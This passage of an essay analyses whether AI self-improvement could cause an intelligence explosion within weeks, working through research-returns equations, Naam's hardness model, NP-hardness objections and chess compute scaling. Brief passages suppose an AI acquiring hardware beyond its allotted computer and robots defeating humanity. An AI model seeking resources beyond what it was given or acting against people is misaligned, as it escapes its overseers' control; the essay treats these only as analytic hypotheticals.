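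Yudkowsky attributed the combustion view roughly to Robin Hanson, with whom he had been debating the subject since late 2008, though Hanson had not confirmed that this was fair. Hanson mainly doubts a "local" explosion, in which a small team with a tiny share of the world's resources finds one big improvement in AI architecture and quickly builds on it. Muehlhauser (2016) quotes this scenario from Hanson's book in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. Hanson's objection is partly historical. In a podcast with Richard Hanania, *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (2023), he argued that nothing in the record gives such an event more than a very low starting probability, and that firms, which are already superintelligences of a sort, improve only slowly.

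The comparison with firms gives good reason to doubt that being smarter than any individual is enough for rapid self-improvement. It is a weaker objection to the current form of the idea, because a firm can't copy its best engineer a million times or redesign how she thinks. A leading AI company also wouldn't start out tiny if it could run the millions of AI researchers that Chan and colleagues estimate. Hanson's doubts about one team with one brilliant idea would still stand, but they would barely apply to a huge workforce making many small improvements.

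### The equation behind most current models

Economists have a standard way to represent both the extra help and the extra difficulty. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 for technology in general, and Ord explains how recent writers apply it to AI:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The left-hand side is the speed at which A increases.

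The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 41% faster, because they repeat one another's work or get in one another's way. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = δ · L^λ · A^(−β)

With a fixed number of researchers and β above zero, this rate falls as A rises. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the rate. To keep the rate steady when A doubles, L^λ must grow by a factor of 2^β, so L must grow by a factor of 2^(β/λ). Each doubling of research labour therefore supports λ/β doublings of efficiency. The ratio λ/β is the return to research effort, r.

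So far L has been a number of people. Once AI does all the research, the amount of labour depends on the compute C that runs it and on how efficiently it runs. On a fixed number of chips, twice the efficiency gives twice as many AI researchers, so L = C · A. The growth rate becomes

(dA/dt)/A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

As A rises, the growth rate rises if λ is larger than β, falls if λ is smaller, and stays constant if they are equal, which makes growth exponential. The dividing line is therefore r = λ/β = 1.

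The same result follows from comparing one doubling of A with the next. After a doubling, there are twice as many AI researchers, and together they make progress 2^λ times as fast. The next doubling requires 2^β times as much progress, so it takes 2^β/2^λ, or 2^(β−λ), times as long as the last one. The table assumes no duplicated effort (λ = 1) and a first doubling of six months.

| r | Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
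|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 8.1 months | 20 months | 87 months | 27 years |
| 1 | 2 times | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.4 | 1.6 times | 4.9 months | 2.7 months | 1 month | 2.4 years |

Returns diminish in every row. Even with r = 1.4, each doubling takes 64% more work than the one before, but progress still speeds up because the workforce has grown by 100% in the meantime. Showing that AI improvements keep getting harder to find is therefore not enough to show that self-improvement will fade. The difficulty must also grow faster than the ability to deal with it. *Why AI may not foom* reaches the same threshold without Jones's equation. It sorts possible improvements into tiers that each double the quality of the software, and finds that growth is steady if every tier is twice as hard as the last.

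With r = 0.7, growth in the equation fades but never stops, and efficiency still increases a thousandfold in 27 years. A low r would make a rapid explosion much less likely but still allow an enormous gain over a working lifetime. With r = 1.4, however, all the doublings together take only 33 months, so the equation has a finite-time singularity.

Ord instead uses r for 1 + λ − β, the exponent of A in the combined equation. The two versions of r cross 1 at the same point but differ everywhere else. The rows for 0.7, 1 and 1.4 have exponents of 0.57, 1 and 1.29, so an r of 1.29 in Ord's notation describes the same growth as an r of 1.4 here.

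### How r bears on "weeks"

For efficiency to grow a hundredfold in four weeks, the first doubling would have to take about a day and a half if r is 0.7, 4.2 days if r is 1, and a week if r is 1.4. A higher r allows a slower start, but a first doubling of a week is still 26 times as fast as one of six months. A process with r = 0.7 could also achieve the hundredfold gain within a month if it began fast enough, and then slow down. Whether AI could become superhuman within weeks therefore depends more on how fast self-improvement starts than on whether r is above or below 1.

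A slower process with a high r could eventually reach that speed. With r = 1.4 and a first doubling of six months, efficiency would rise about 100,000-fold over some 32 months, and only then would a further hundredfold gain take four weeks. The AI would have become far more efficient than it was at human level long before those four weeks began, so this isn't a leap from human to superhuman within weeks.

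A sudden increase in research labour could cause a fast start, and for a given increase the speed-up depends only on λ. Suppose automation multiplies the labour by a thousand when efficiency is doubling every six months. With λ = 1, the doubling time drops to under five hours, and with λ = 0.5, to about six days. People who agree on r can therefore disagree greatly about the first month. A doubling time of five hours is hardly credible, since training a single large model now takes months. The equation allows it because it accounts for researchers and ideas but not for time spent waiting.

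### When better AI doesn't mean more research

The step L = C · A assumes that doubling efficiency doubles the research effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, replace it with quantities that researchers could measure. In their version, AI progress accelerates without any growth in outside inputs if

r × a × b > 1

where b is the percentage by which AI capabilities rise when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%, and a is the percentage by which total research effort rises when capabilities rise by 1%. In the simpler model, a × b equals 1. It could easily be lower. Research effort includes experiments as well as thinking, and better AI doesn't add chips to run them on. If a × b were only 0.5, an r of 1.4 would give a product of 0.7. With λ = 1, each doubling would then take 16% longer than the last instead of 18% less time.

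Cunningham and colleagues conclude that fully automating AI research would not be enough to make progress accelerate self-sustainingly, so they criticize Good's word "unquestionably". They roughly estimate that the feedback is still too weak today, though it is getting stronger. Besides experiments, the bottleneck might be data, computing power for training, or human judgment if AI can do most but not all of the research.

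Uneven progress could also produce a short burst of improvement. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. If it makes that process ten times as efficient, overall efficiency rises by 82%. At a hundred times, it rises by 98%, and no further improvement to that process can more than double it. Early measurements would show rapid improvement, which would then stall until AI learned to speed up the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts because AI helps most where it is easy to check whether a change worked. For example, testing whether a program runs faster is easier than testing whether a new architecture will be better at full scale.

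The abilities that feed back into AI research may also differ from the ones people care about. Chalmers anticipated this problem and restated his argument without the word "intelligence". The restated argument requires an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others, such as doing science. If the link is weak, programming ability may explode without the others. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow capabilities, which speed up the search for better algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. A narrow acceleration could quickly make AI superhuman at optimizing code while its legal or medical work improved at the old pace.

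Other omissions make the standard model too pessimistic. Ord points out that it describes a labour explosion, in which AI researchers become cheaper and more numerous but no more capable. An AI could also put some effort into making its successors more intelligent, and would presumably do so whenever that was more productive, so he regards the model as something of a lower bound. Compute need not stay fixed either, because more capable AI brings in more revenue, which buys more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues show that these economic loops could sustain acceleration even if better algorithms alone could not. But they expect the loops to be slower, and buying and installing chips would contribute little to a jump that lasts weeks.

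### Faster than any exponential, but never infinite

In the standard equation, growth that outruns every exponential always has a singularity. Moravec's intermediate case showed that the two can come apart, and Ord uses a simpler equation of the same kind,

dA/dt = A · log A

which could arise if A counts AI researchers and each of them becomes slightly more productive as their number grows, because they learn a little from one another. The growth rate, log A, rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential.

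Suppose A starts at 2 and first doubles in six months. The next three doublings take 3.5, 2.5 and 1.9 months, and the tenth takes about 25 days. The doublings keep getting shorter, but their total time grows without limit, so A never becomes infinite. The times in Moravec's series (a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on) also add up without limit.

This curve never becomes infinite, but it stays ahead of the singular curve with r = 1.4 over any range that is likely to matter. It completes ten doublings in 21 months, while the singular curve takes 29. The singular curve overtakes it only after about 46 doublings, when both have grown about 70 trillion-fold.

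It also follows that nobody could tell from early data whether a singularity lay ahead. Suppose some measure of AI, A, grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. Ord shows that if the pattern continued, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It would grow about 1,300-fold in the first year but never become infinite, although many people would suspect a singularity from the first three months. A singularity depends on the whole future course of growth, so a few months of r above 1 are only limited evidence of one. Ord adds that no singularity is possible if every round of improvement takes at least some fixed minimum time, however large the improvements are.

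### What would end the growth

Growth would eventually stop in any case, and Ord lists several possible limits. Intelligence itself may have a limit, since even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, could lose an unfair game, and could not predict a chaotic system far ahead. Energy and materials are also limited, because the solar system has only one star and expansion beyond it would be slow.

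Other ceilings may be much lower. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible program for the same chip. Training data lacks much of what people know but never write down. The first self-improving AI might also have a flaw that stops it well before any of these limits. Individual components can have low ceilings too. Cunningham and colleagues note that if the code that does the arithmetic on a chip already uses 50% of the chip's capacity, even the best programmer can only double its efficiency.

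A ceiling is hard to see from below. In the usual equation for growth that levels off,

dA/dt = k · A · (1 − A/K)

A grows almost exponentially at first and then flattens out at the ceiling, K. At 1% of the ceiling, the growth rate is 99% of what it would be without one, and at half the ceiling it is 50%. The same correction works for faster kinds of growth. A could therefore have accelerated undisturbed for years and still be only a few doublings below the ceiling.

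Growth on a singular curve also reaches its fastest part only if the ceiling is high enough. With r = 1.4 and a first doubling of six months, efficiency rises from about 100,000 times its starting level to about ten million times during the four-week hundredfold gain. Any ceiling below ten million times would cut that gain short. For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms reduced the compute needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

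## Does computational hardness limit self-improvement?

Self-improvement slows down if the difficulty of finding better designs grows faster than the AI's ability to find them. Several critics of the intelligence explosion think there is reason to expect this, because designing a better AI involves NP-hard problems. No known method solves every case of such a problem both quickly and exactly. If each improvement requires solving a larger case than the last, the computation needed may soon outgrow the AI's gains.

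NP-hard problems come up at nearly every stage of building and running an AI:

- Training a neural network means finding weights, its adjustable numbers, that fit the training examples. Fitting every example exactly is NP-hard even for some networks of three artificial neurons.
- Laying out a chip means placing its components so that the wires between them are as short as possible in total.
- Planning means finding the shortest sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal.
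- Exact probabilistic inference means calculating how likely one uncertain fact is given others that bear on it, such as the chance of a disease given several symptoms and test results.

Suppose a planner has two options at each step and tries every possible plan. There are 2ⁿ plans of n steps, so each doubling of compute lets it look one step further ahead. A planner that can look 50 steps ahead would have to become about a thousand times as efficient to look 60 steps ahead. If an AI's skill at research were proportional to how far ahead it could plan, going from 50 steps to 51 would make it about 2% more skilled, and the next step would take twice as much work, so self-improvement would become very slow almost immediately.

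In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh argued that even exponential improvement cannot overcome computational complexity. He expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, but doubted that it would come from runaway growth and thought people might have to painfully program much of it themselves.

### What early AI programs ran into

In the late 1950s, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell built the General Problem Solver, which they hoped would be a first step towards superhuman machine intelligence. Given enough computing power, it could solve any fully specified symbolic puzzle, but it did badly on practical problems. Simon and Newell also tried to make it improve itself. The historian Edward Geist tells this story in *Is Artificial Intelligence Really an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015), his review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, to explain why he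 doesn't expect an intelligence explosion.

AI researchers concluded in the 1970s that a program's power came mostly from the knowledge it contained, and that almost any method of reasoning would do. But when they gave their programs more knowledge, they ran into computational hardness again. By the end of the 1980s, they had found that answering a simple question could take exponential time in the worst case, even with a very simple language for recording knowledge. A machine might therefore store far more knowledge than any person has, but take longer and longer to use it. Geist thought this would probably prevent superintelligence from emerging suddenly, but did not see it as a barrier to human-level AI.

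He expected neural networks to face the same trade-off. Today's language models largely avoid it by giving up the guarantee of a correct answer. The worst-case results apply to programs that must always be right. A language model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for each token of its answer, however hard the question is, without searching its training text, and some of its answers are wrong.

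Geist's other example is closer to self-improvement. Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO could change its own concepts, including its rules for discovering new rules. In 1981, Lenat entered it in a national war game tournament where each player designed a fleet of spaceships. EURISKO found a combination of loopholes that made its fleet unbeatable. The organizers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again with a completely different strategy.

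But most of EURISKO's ideas were stupid, and it could identify the pointless ones only by testing them exhaustively in simulated games. Lenat had to weed out the futile lines of investigation himself, and he gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and the program 40%. He eventually had to restrict its ability to modify itself because some of its changes damaged it. EURISKO is good evidence that self-improvement needs judgment about which ideas are worth pursuing, but weaker evidence that computational hardness limits it, since better judgment would have avoided much of the testing.

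### Naam's model

Ramez Naam, the critic of METR's time horizons, quantified the hardness argument in two 2014 blog posts, both of which Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes at length. The first post, *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears*, uses computational chemistry as its main example. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than in the 1950s, yet simulating molecules is still hard because the computation required grows much faster than the size of the molecule. Even the fastest and least accurate methods need four times as much computation for a molecule twice the size.

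Naam suggested that designing intelligence might be similar. If it is, he wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. He got this figure by assuming that a mind of intelligence 2 can build a mind of intelligence √2, or 1.41, which is about 70% of 2. But by this rule a team of intelligence 1 could build only a mind of intelligence 1, and Naam had assumed that the team built one of intelligence 2. Gwern objects more simply that the AI could copy itself, which would give it a successor 100% as intelligent with almost no effort.

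The second post, *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye*, has a more consistent model, which one of Naam's readers worked out in a spreadsheet. It defines intelligence as the ability to do AI research and assumes that a mind of 1 can build a mind of 2. If difficulty grows with the square of intelligence, a mind of 2 is four times as hard to build as a mind of 1, and the rule for each round is

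(next mind)² = 4 × (current mind)

or, taking square roots, next mind = 2 × √(current mind). The series runs 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on. It never passes 4, because a mind of 4 can build only another mind of 4.

Naam concluded that a runaway is impossible in almost any case where difficulty rises faster than intelligence. This is correct in his model, but the ceiling on intelligence can still be very high. If difficulty grows with intelligence to the power p, the ceiling is 2^(p/(p−1)). This is 2.83 when p is 3 and 8 when p is 1.5, but 2,048 when p is 1.1, where the tenth round takes the AI past 100. If difficulty grows exponentially, as eˣ, the ceiling is about 3.1, not much lower than in the quadratic case.

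The ceiling depends on two assumptions. The first is that every mind builds its successor from scratch, whereas AI developers normally keep the code, data and methods they already have. If each mind builds on the last, going from an intelligence of 1 to 2 takes only 4 − 1 = 3 units of work. A mind of intelligence 1 therefore does 3 units in a round, and a mind of intelligence 2 does 6. Those 6 units raise the difficulty from 4 to 10, so the next mind has an intelligence of √10, or about 3.16. The second assumption is that every round gets the same time and hardware. Gwern objects that fixed resources fit only a few scenarios, such as an AI confined to a single computer, since a powerful AI could usually get more. If resources double every round, so does intelligence, even when every mind starts from scratch.

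| Round | From scratch, fixed effort (Naam) | Building on the last mind, fixed effort | From scratch, effort doubles each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.83 | 3.16 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.36 | 4.41 | 8 |
| 4 | 3.67 | 5.72 | 16 |
| 10 | 3.995 | 14 | 1,024 |

In the middle column, the gain settles at about 1.5 per round, and reaching 100 takes nearly 70 rounds. The standard equation with r = 0.5 gives the same growth, which slows but never stops. Naam was therefore right that quadratic difficulty prevents acceleration on fixed resources, but wrong that it stops progress at a fixed level. The right-hand column needs extra effort from outside the model, because his definition of intelligence already includes the AI's own growing ability to do research. A company could supply that effort over years by buying chips, but it could hardly double its chips in every round of a leap lasting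 weeks.

The model also has little to do with NP-hardness. Naam's ceiling appears even if difficulty grows only as n², and a method that takes n² steps counts as fast in complexity theory. His result follows from his assumption that difficulty grows faster than ability, which he supported only by analogy with problems such as chemistry.

The science fiction writer William Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, agreed with Naam that AI would not become superhuman in minutes, days or weeks. He added that testing improvements takes time. Trying 1,000 ideas one after another, with 10 hours of training and 2 hours of tests for each, would take an AI 1.4 years. But he expected a slower transformation through copying and cheaper hardware. If computing power doubles every 18 months, an AI that first needs 10,000 computers would need 100 after ten years and one after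 twenty.

### Worst cases and ordinary ones

Gwern spells out the argument that computational hardness would keep AI weak. It starts from the premise that most tasks an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard or similarly difficult, so any agent can solve only small cases. The best agent would then solve slightly larger cases than the others, earn slightly larger rewards, and have only slightly more effect on the world in the long run. On this argument, if that is true of each AI, it is true of all of them together. Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but thinks most of the premises are doubtful or false.

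He starts with the claim that the tasks are NP-hard, which generally holds only for exact answers that cover the worst cases. Real cases of the shortest-route problem are often manageable, and people have found the shortest round trip through 85,900 places. By 2007, they had also found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. People routinely use programs for other NP-hard problems in computer security and theorem proving.

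Neural networks are an even clearer example. Fitting a three-neuron network exactly to its training data can be NP-hard, yet companies train networks with billions of weights. They almost certainly don't find the best possible weights, but they don't need to, and they stop training when the results are good enough.

Changing the problem also helps. A warehouse robot that sees badly can follow barcode tags on the floor. Protein folding, one of Naam's examples, can be exponentially hard to calculate exactly, but Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned from proteins with known structures and accurately predicts the shapes of many others without simulating how they fold. To do this, it needed a great deal of data from decades of laboratory work.

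Walsh conceded that much of AI consists of finding workable answers to problems that are intractable in the worst case, but he pointed out that some problems are hard even to approximate. One example is a list of conditions, each of which names three yes-or-no choices and holds if at least one goes the right way. Flipping a coin for every choice satisfies seven eighths of the conditions on average, since a condition fails only if all three coins land wrong. Guaranteeing any fixed fraction above seven eighths is NP-hard, even when some set of choices would satisfy every condition. This too is a worst-case result, and the lists that come up in practice are often much easier.

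Practical work sometimes produces hard instances. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes in *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll* that asking for the best possible solution often leads to them. This could matter for an AI that had already made its chips and code very efficient and was looking for the last few percent. It matters much less while large gains are still available from untried methods.

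New kinds of computer probably won't remove the limits. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, a reply to Walsh, Roman Yampolskiy (2017) suggested that quantum computers or some undiscovered kind of machine could get around most of them. Aaronson (2005) had surveyed many such proposals in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, from quantum computing to soap bubbles and time travel, and did not believe that any would solve NP-complete problems efficiently. Yampolskiy was more convincing about Walsh's other example, undecidable problems, which no algorithm can solve in every case. A system doesn't have to solve them to be superintelligent, because there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty.

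### How much is a small advantage worth?

Two agents can face the same growth in difficulty and still differ greatly in speed, because complexity theory ignores constant factors, such as one machine being a thousand times as fast as another. Gwern notes that better code and specialized chips can bring gains of several orders of magnitude, and thinks this lets the best agent handle problems several times as large. He is right for methods that take n² steps, where a thousandfold speed-up allows problems 32 times as large. But the same speed-up adds only 10 to the problem size for methods that take 2ⁿ steps, which supports the claim that the best agent is only slightly ahead.

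A small advantage can still be worth a lot. An investor who beats the market by 1% every year can make a fortune, and a horse can win a race by a fraction of a second. Advantages also accumulate over repeated games. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak Elo rating of about 2882 with the 3358 of a leading chess program of 2016. The gap gives the program an expected score of 94% in a single game. If every game has a winner, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches.

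These examples involve competition, where whoever is better wins, even if only slightly better. They are a good reply to the claim that AI can't overtake people in business or war. But an AI searching for a better design has no opponent to beat. The difficulty of the search doesn't depend on how good anyone else is, and a researcher who is 1% better than a rival may find the design only 1% sooner.

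On a task with a threshold, success can come suddenly. *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a model in which the chance of success at any one task rises along an S-shaped curve with the logarithm of compute. Doubling the compute hardly helps when the task is far too hard for the AI or when the AI already succeeds reliably. In between, a few doublings can turn a nearly hopeless task into a routine one. If AI research includes such tasks, steady and expensive gains in ability could produce sudden gains in what AI can do without human help.

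Gwern also compares the brains of animals. A fly has about 250,000 neurons, a mouse 71 million and a cat 760 million, but a mouse does not seem 284 times as intelligent as a fly. People have 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat. Each extra neuron probably added less than the one before, yet people went to the moon and changed the planet. The consequences can therefore be enormous even when returns diminish. The comparison gives little support for a fast transition, however, because evolution took hundreds of millions of years to add those neurons.

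AI could also have large effects without solving harder problems than people can. Training a world-class Go player takes more than 15 years, but copying a program takes almost no time. Billions of human-level AIs running on ordinary smartphones would transform society, even if none could plan or calculate better than a person. Their owners could also give them more hardware. Computational hardness doesn't prevent any of this, although it may limit what a larger workforce can discover.

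### People face the same limits

Gwern quotes Aaronson's point that if NP-hard problems have no fast solution, this limits all classical digital computers and plausibly human brains too. To defeat humanity, robots would only need imperfect rules of thumb that work better than the ones people got from evolution, not fast, exact answers to arbitrary NP-hard problems.

Mathematicians prove theorems even though finding proofs is NP-hard or worse in general. Aaronson explains that human mathematics is hit-or-miss. Mathematicians rely on rules of thumb from a billion years of evolution and a few thousand years of mathematics, and they don't usually care about arbitrary mathematical questions. An AI researcher could likewise choose which improvements to pursue, and skip a hard design problem when an easier one would help as much.

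Hardness could prevent superhuman AI only if the difficulty became overwhelming just above human ability, and no theorem shows that it does. Walsh admitted that there is no reason to suppose human intelligence is close to a limit, but saw equally little reason to suppose the limits are far above us. Human engineers have improved AI a great deal while facing the same hard problems, so hardness can't make improvement impossible at their level of ability. It could still make the next improvements take more work than earlier ones.

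Computability theory implies that a person with unlimited time and paper could carry out any computation that a machine can. Some people wrongly infer that an AI could never think anything a person couldn't. But a person who needs a million years to follow a machine's reasoning doesn't understand it in any useful sense. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Aaronson argues that how efficiently something can be computed matters philosophically as well as practically.

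### A proof that human-like AI is intractable?

Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and four colleagues published a more direct impossibility argument in 2024. Their paper, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, includes a theorem about a learner that gets examples of how people behave in different situations and has to find a program that behaves suitably in new ones. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch online journal for language and literature, reported from a talk by van Rooij that, "without additional assumptions on the class of models", this task is NP-hard even if the program only has to be approximately right.

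The preprint's conclusion was much broader. Baldur Bjarnason (2023), a web developer, quotes its claim that making human-like or human-level minds is intractable "even under highly idealised conditions". If that is right, AI companies could not start an intelligence explosion by training a human-level AI on human data, and the question of whether such an AI could become superhuman within weeks would not arise.

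Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the original paper's proof doesn't match its informal argument. The argument is about the situations people face and how they behave in them, but the proof allows examples from any source, as long as a computer could generate them quickly.

Some sources produce patterns that are practically impossible to learn. Suppose each situation is a strongly encrypted message, and the correct behaviour is to say the first word of the decrypted text. Anyone with the key can generate examples quickly, but learning the rule from those examples would mean breaking the encryption. A theorem that covers every source has to cover such cases too. Human behaviour might be just as hard to learn, or it might have a structure that makes it much easier, and the proof doesn't show which.

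Guerzhoy agreed that no one has proved that human-level AI is inevitable, but he saw fundamental barriers to this style of hardness proof. To repair the argument, someone would have to describe human behaviour precisely enough to show that learning it is hard, and nobody has such a description.

The theorem is also about imitation, whereas human-level AI, in the sense that matters here, has to match a skilled person at intellectual work. It can work in a quite different way and learn from sources other than human behaviour. For example, a program can learn whether its code works by testing it, without a human example to copy.

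Landgrebe and Smith (2026) make the impossibility argument on different grounds in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They argue that human-level general AI is mathematically impossible because no model can capture the behaviour of complex systems such as people and their surroundings. These systems keep changing in ways that make their past a poor guide to their future. A faster search would not answer this objection, because it is about whether an adequate model can exist at all.

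Landgrebe and Smith also reject the evidence from rising benchmark scores, citing training data that contains the test questions, badly constructed tests, and developers who optimize for the score. These problems are real, but they don't explain how AI writes most of the code at the companies that develop it. Predicting an open-ended world may well be beyond any model. AI research requires less than that, since much of it is done on computers, where a program can try a change and measure the result. The objection is stronger against AI that would be superhuman in nearly all fields.

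### From hard problems to returns on research

If NP-hard problems have no fast solution, then no AI, however intelligent, will find the best possible chip layout or the best possible weights for every large network. An AI with good rules of thumb may come close, and brute force can sometimes improve the result further. But brute force takes compute, and an AI limited to the machines its developer already owns cannot multiply its compute a thousandfold in a few weeks. To become superhuman that quickly, it would have to rely mainly on better ideas about where to search.

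Hardness results don't show how many such ideas are left. They relate the work a problem takes to the size of its input, while r relates research effort to gains in algorithmic efficiency. In his Princeton CITP posts, Felten called the connection between the two a question for complexity theory. He judged it very plausible that machine design has the same diminishing returns as chess, but this doesn't follow from any theorem. He noted that if intelligence grew at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it would rise only slightly faster than a straight line. He put the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion, which is reasonable as a reply to Good's "unquestionably".

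Progress can accelerate even when the search is exponentially hard. Suppose that each step towards a better AI takes twice as much work as the step before, as in a search through 2ⁿ designs. If every step makes AI 10% more efficient, a doubling of efficiency takes about seven steps, so each doubling takes more than a hundred times as much work as the last. That gives an r of about 0.14, and self-improvement fades quickly. If every step instead makes AI 2.5 times as efficient, the search is just as hard, but r is about 1.3. The AI's capacity for research then grows faster than the work needed for the next step, and progress on fixed compute speeds up, provided that research effort rises in line with efficiency.

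## What do chess, Go and mathematics show about search and speed?

Chess and Go have a long record of how much stronger programs became with extra computing power, so they show how much computing power an exponentially growing search needs in practice. A chess program looks ahead by searching a tree of positions, in which every legal move leads to a new position with further moves. If each player always has 10 moves to choose from, looking four moves ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means examining a million.

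A program that can examine C positions, with b moves available in each, generally searches log C / log b moves ahead. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so doubling the compute lets the program search about a fifth of a move further. In Go, which has about 250 legal moves per position, doubling it adds about an eighth of a move.

Better algorithms can increase search depth more than faster hardware can. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. If it had followed every branch, it would have seen fewer than seven moves ahead in that time. A technique called alpha-beta pruning skips any branch that provably can't affect the choice of move. If the search happens to examine moves in the best order, pruning doubles the depth to nearly 14. To reach that depth without pruning, Deep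 Blue would have needed to be 36 billion times as fast.

### How many Elo points does a doubling buy?

Searching even a fraction of a move deeper makes a program stronger. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compared the ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 with the computing power they used. Ten times the compute was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, or about 73 per doubling, which is enough for a program to score about 60% against its earlier version. When Deep Blue's engineers planned their machine, they estimated a similar gain of 200 points for ten times the speed, or 60 per doubling. In Go since 1990, ten times the compute was associated with a gain of 246 points.

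Stockfish, the best chess program in July 2021, was 665 points stronger than Magnus Carlsen at his peak. At the rate chess strength rises with compute, a program of Carlsen's strength would need about 560 times as much compute to close that gap. Chess programs gained 37.6 points a year on average, so a gain of that size would take nearly 18 years.

Thompson and colleagues find that compute explains 88% of the variation in chess strength, which leaves 12% for everything else, including better algorithms. This probably overstates hardware's contribution. Computers and programs improved over the same years, so a comparison with compute alone counts some of the gains from better programs as gains from hardware. The paper cites a finding that a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on a single ordinary PC from 1994. However, the Deep Blue team's estimate of the contribution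 from faster hardware isn't much lower than 88%.

The same pattern of exponential inputs and roughly linear gains turned up in three practical fields:

| Field | Measure | Effect of ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points higher |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points higher |
| Three-day weather forecasts | Average temperature error | 0.33 °F lower |
| Protein folding | Match to the real shape, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points higher |
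| Oil exploration at BP | Share of wells that find oil | 43 percentage points higher |

The weather figures are solid, and the physics explains them. Doubling a forecast model's resolution in all three dimensions takes eight times the computation. The evidence for the last two rows is thin, because only five protein-folding systems had usable figures for compute and the researchers dropped three of the four oil companies they had meant to study. These three practical measures also have limits. Forecast error can't fall below zero, and a score out of 100 can't grow exponentially for long.

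### If designing machines is like playing chess

Felten's suggestion that intelligence might grow at a rate proportional to its own logarithm came from chess. Suppose that multiplying a machine's intelligence, I, only adds a fixed amount to its performance as a designer of machines, just as multiplying compute only adds Elo points. The equation for self-improvement is then

dI/dt = k · log I

and in the long run I grows like T log T, where T is the time elapsed, as Felten noted on the CITP blog. A machine with an intelligence of a million would improve only six times as fast as one with an intelligence of ten, because its logarithm is six times as large. In percentage terms, growth would soon be negligible.

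The result depends on measuring design performance on a scale like Elo, which is itself a logarithm. A gain of 242 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by four. Measured in odds, ten times the compute therefore gives four times the strength, which makes strength proportional to compute raised to the power 0.6. If a machine's performance as a designer behaves like that, the equation becomes

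dI/dt = k · I^0.6

and I grows like T^2.5. This is much faster than T log T, though percentage growth still fades, at about the pace of the standard equation with r = 0.7. The chess data are exactly the same in both versions.

When readers raised the objection about logarithms, Felten replied in CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) that Elo is the natural measure of chess skill. Chess officials adopted it long before anyone argued about AI, and the U.S. Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 points wide. That makes Elo convenient for ranking people, but it gives no reason to think that the rate at which a designer improves machines increases linearly with an Elo-like measure of skill, as Felten's equation requires.

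He also replied that nobody can play better than perfectly, which holds on either scale. A player who errs on 1% of moves in games of fifty moves each plays about half her games without an error, so she scores at least 25% against a perfect opponent and is at most 200 points weaker. The computer scientist Ken Regan had estimated from the error rates of real programs that perfect play would rate about 3600. The best programs were already rated 3400 to 3500, and Felten expected their progress to flatten out within a few years.

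Chess programs were clearly near the limit of possible play, and that limit is far above the best human play. Regan estimates that perfect play is about 700 Elo points above Carlsen's peak rating, which means odds of roughly 60 to 1 against Carlsen. If people fell that far short at a game they had studied for centuries, they may be no closer to the limit in designing AI, a far younger subject.

### Thorstad's version

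*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) uses the same data in a philosophical argument against the claim that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds ours by orders of magnitude. Thorstad thinks such growth is so unlikely in advance that believing in it requires very strong evidence, which he thinks its defenders haven't supplied. He doesn't claim that it is impossible.

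Part of his case is that growth rarely keeps accelerating. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model predicted it would reach infinity in 2026. The population in 2026 is a little over eight billion, and the United Nations projection he cites levels off at about 11 billion by 2100. He likewise objects to Chalmers's example of Alan Turing, because one early success, before anyone had used up the easy improvements, can't show that returns stay high over a long series of improvements.

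Thorstad also compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, since the easiest discoveries are made first. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. AI researchers would face the same difficulty. However, the standard equation already allows for this, and growth can still speed up under it.

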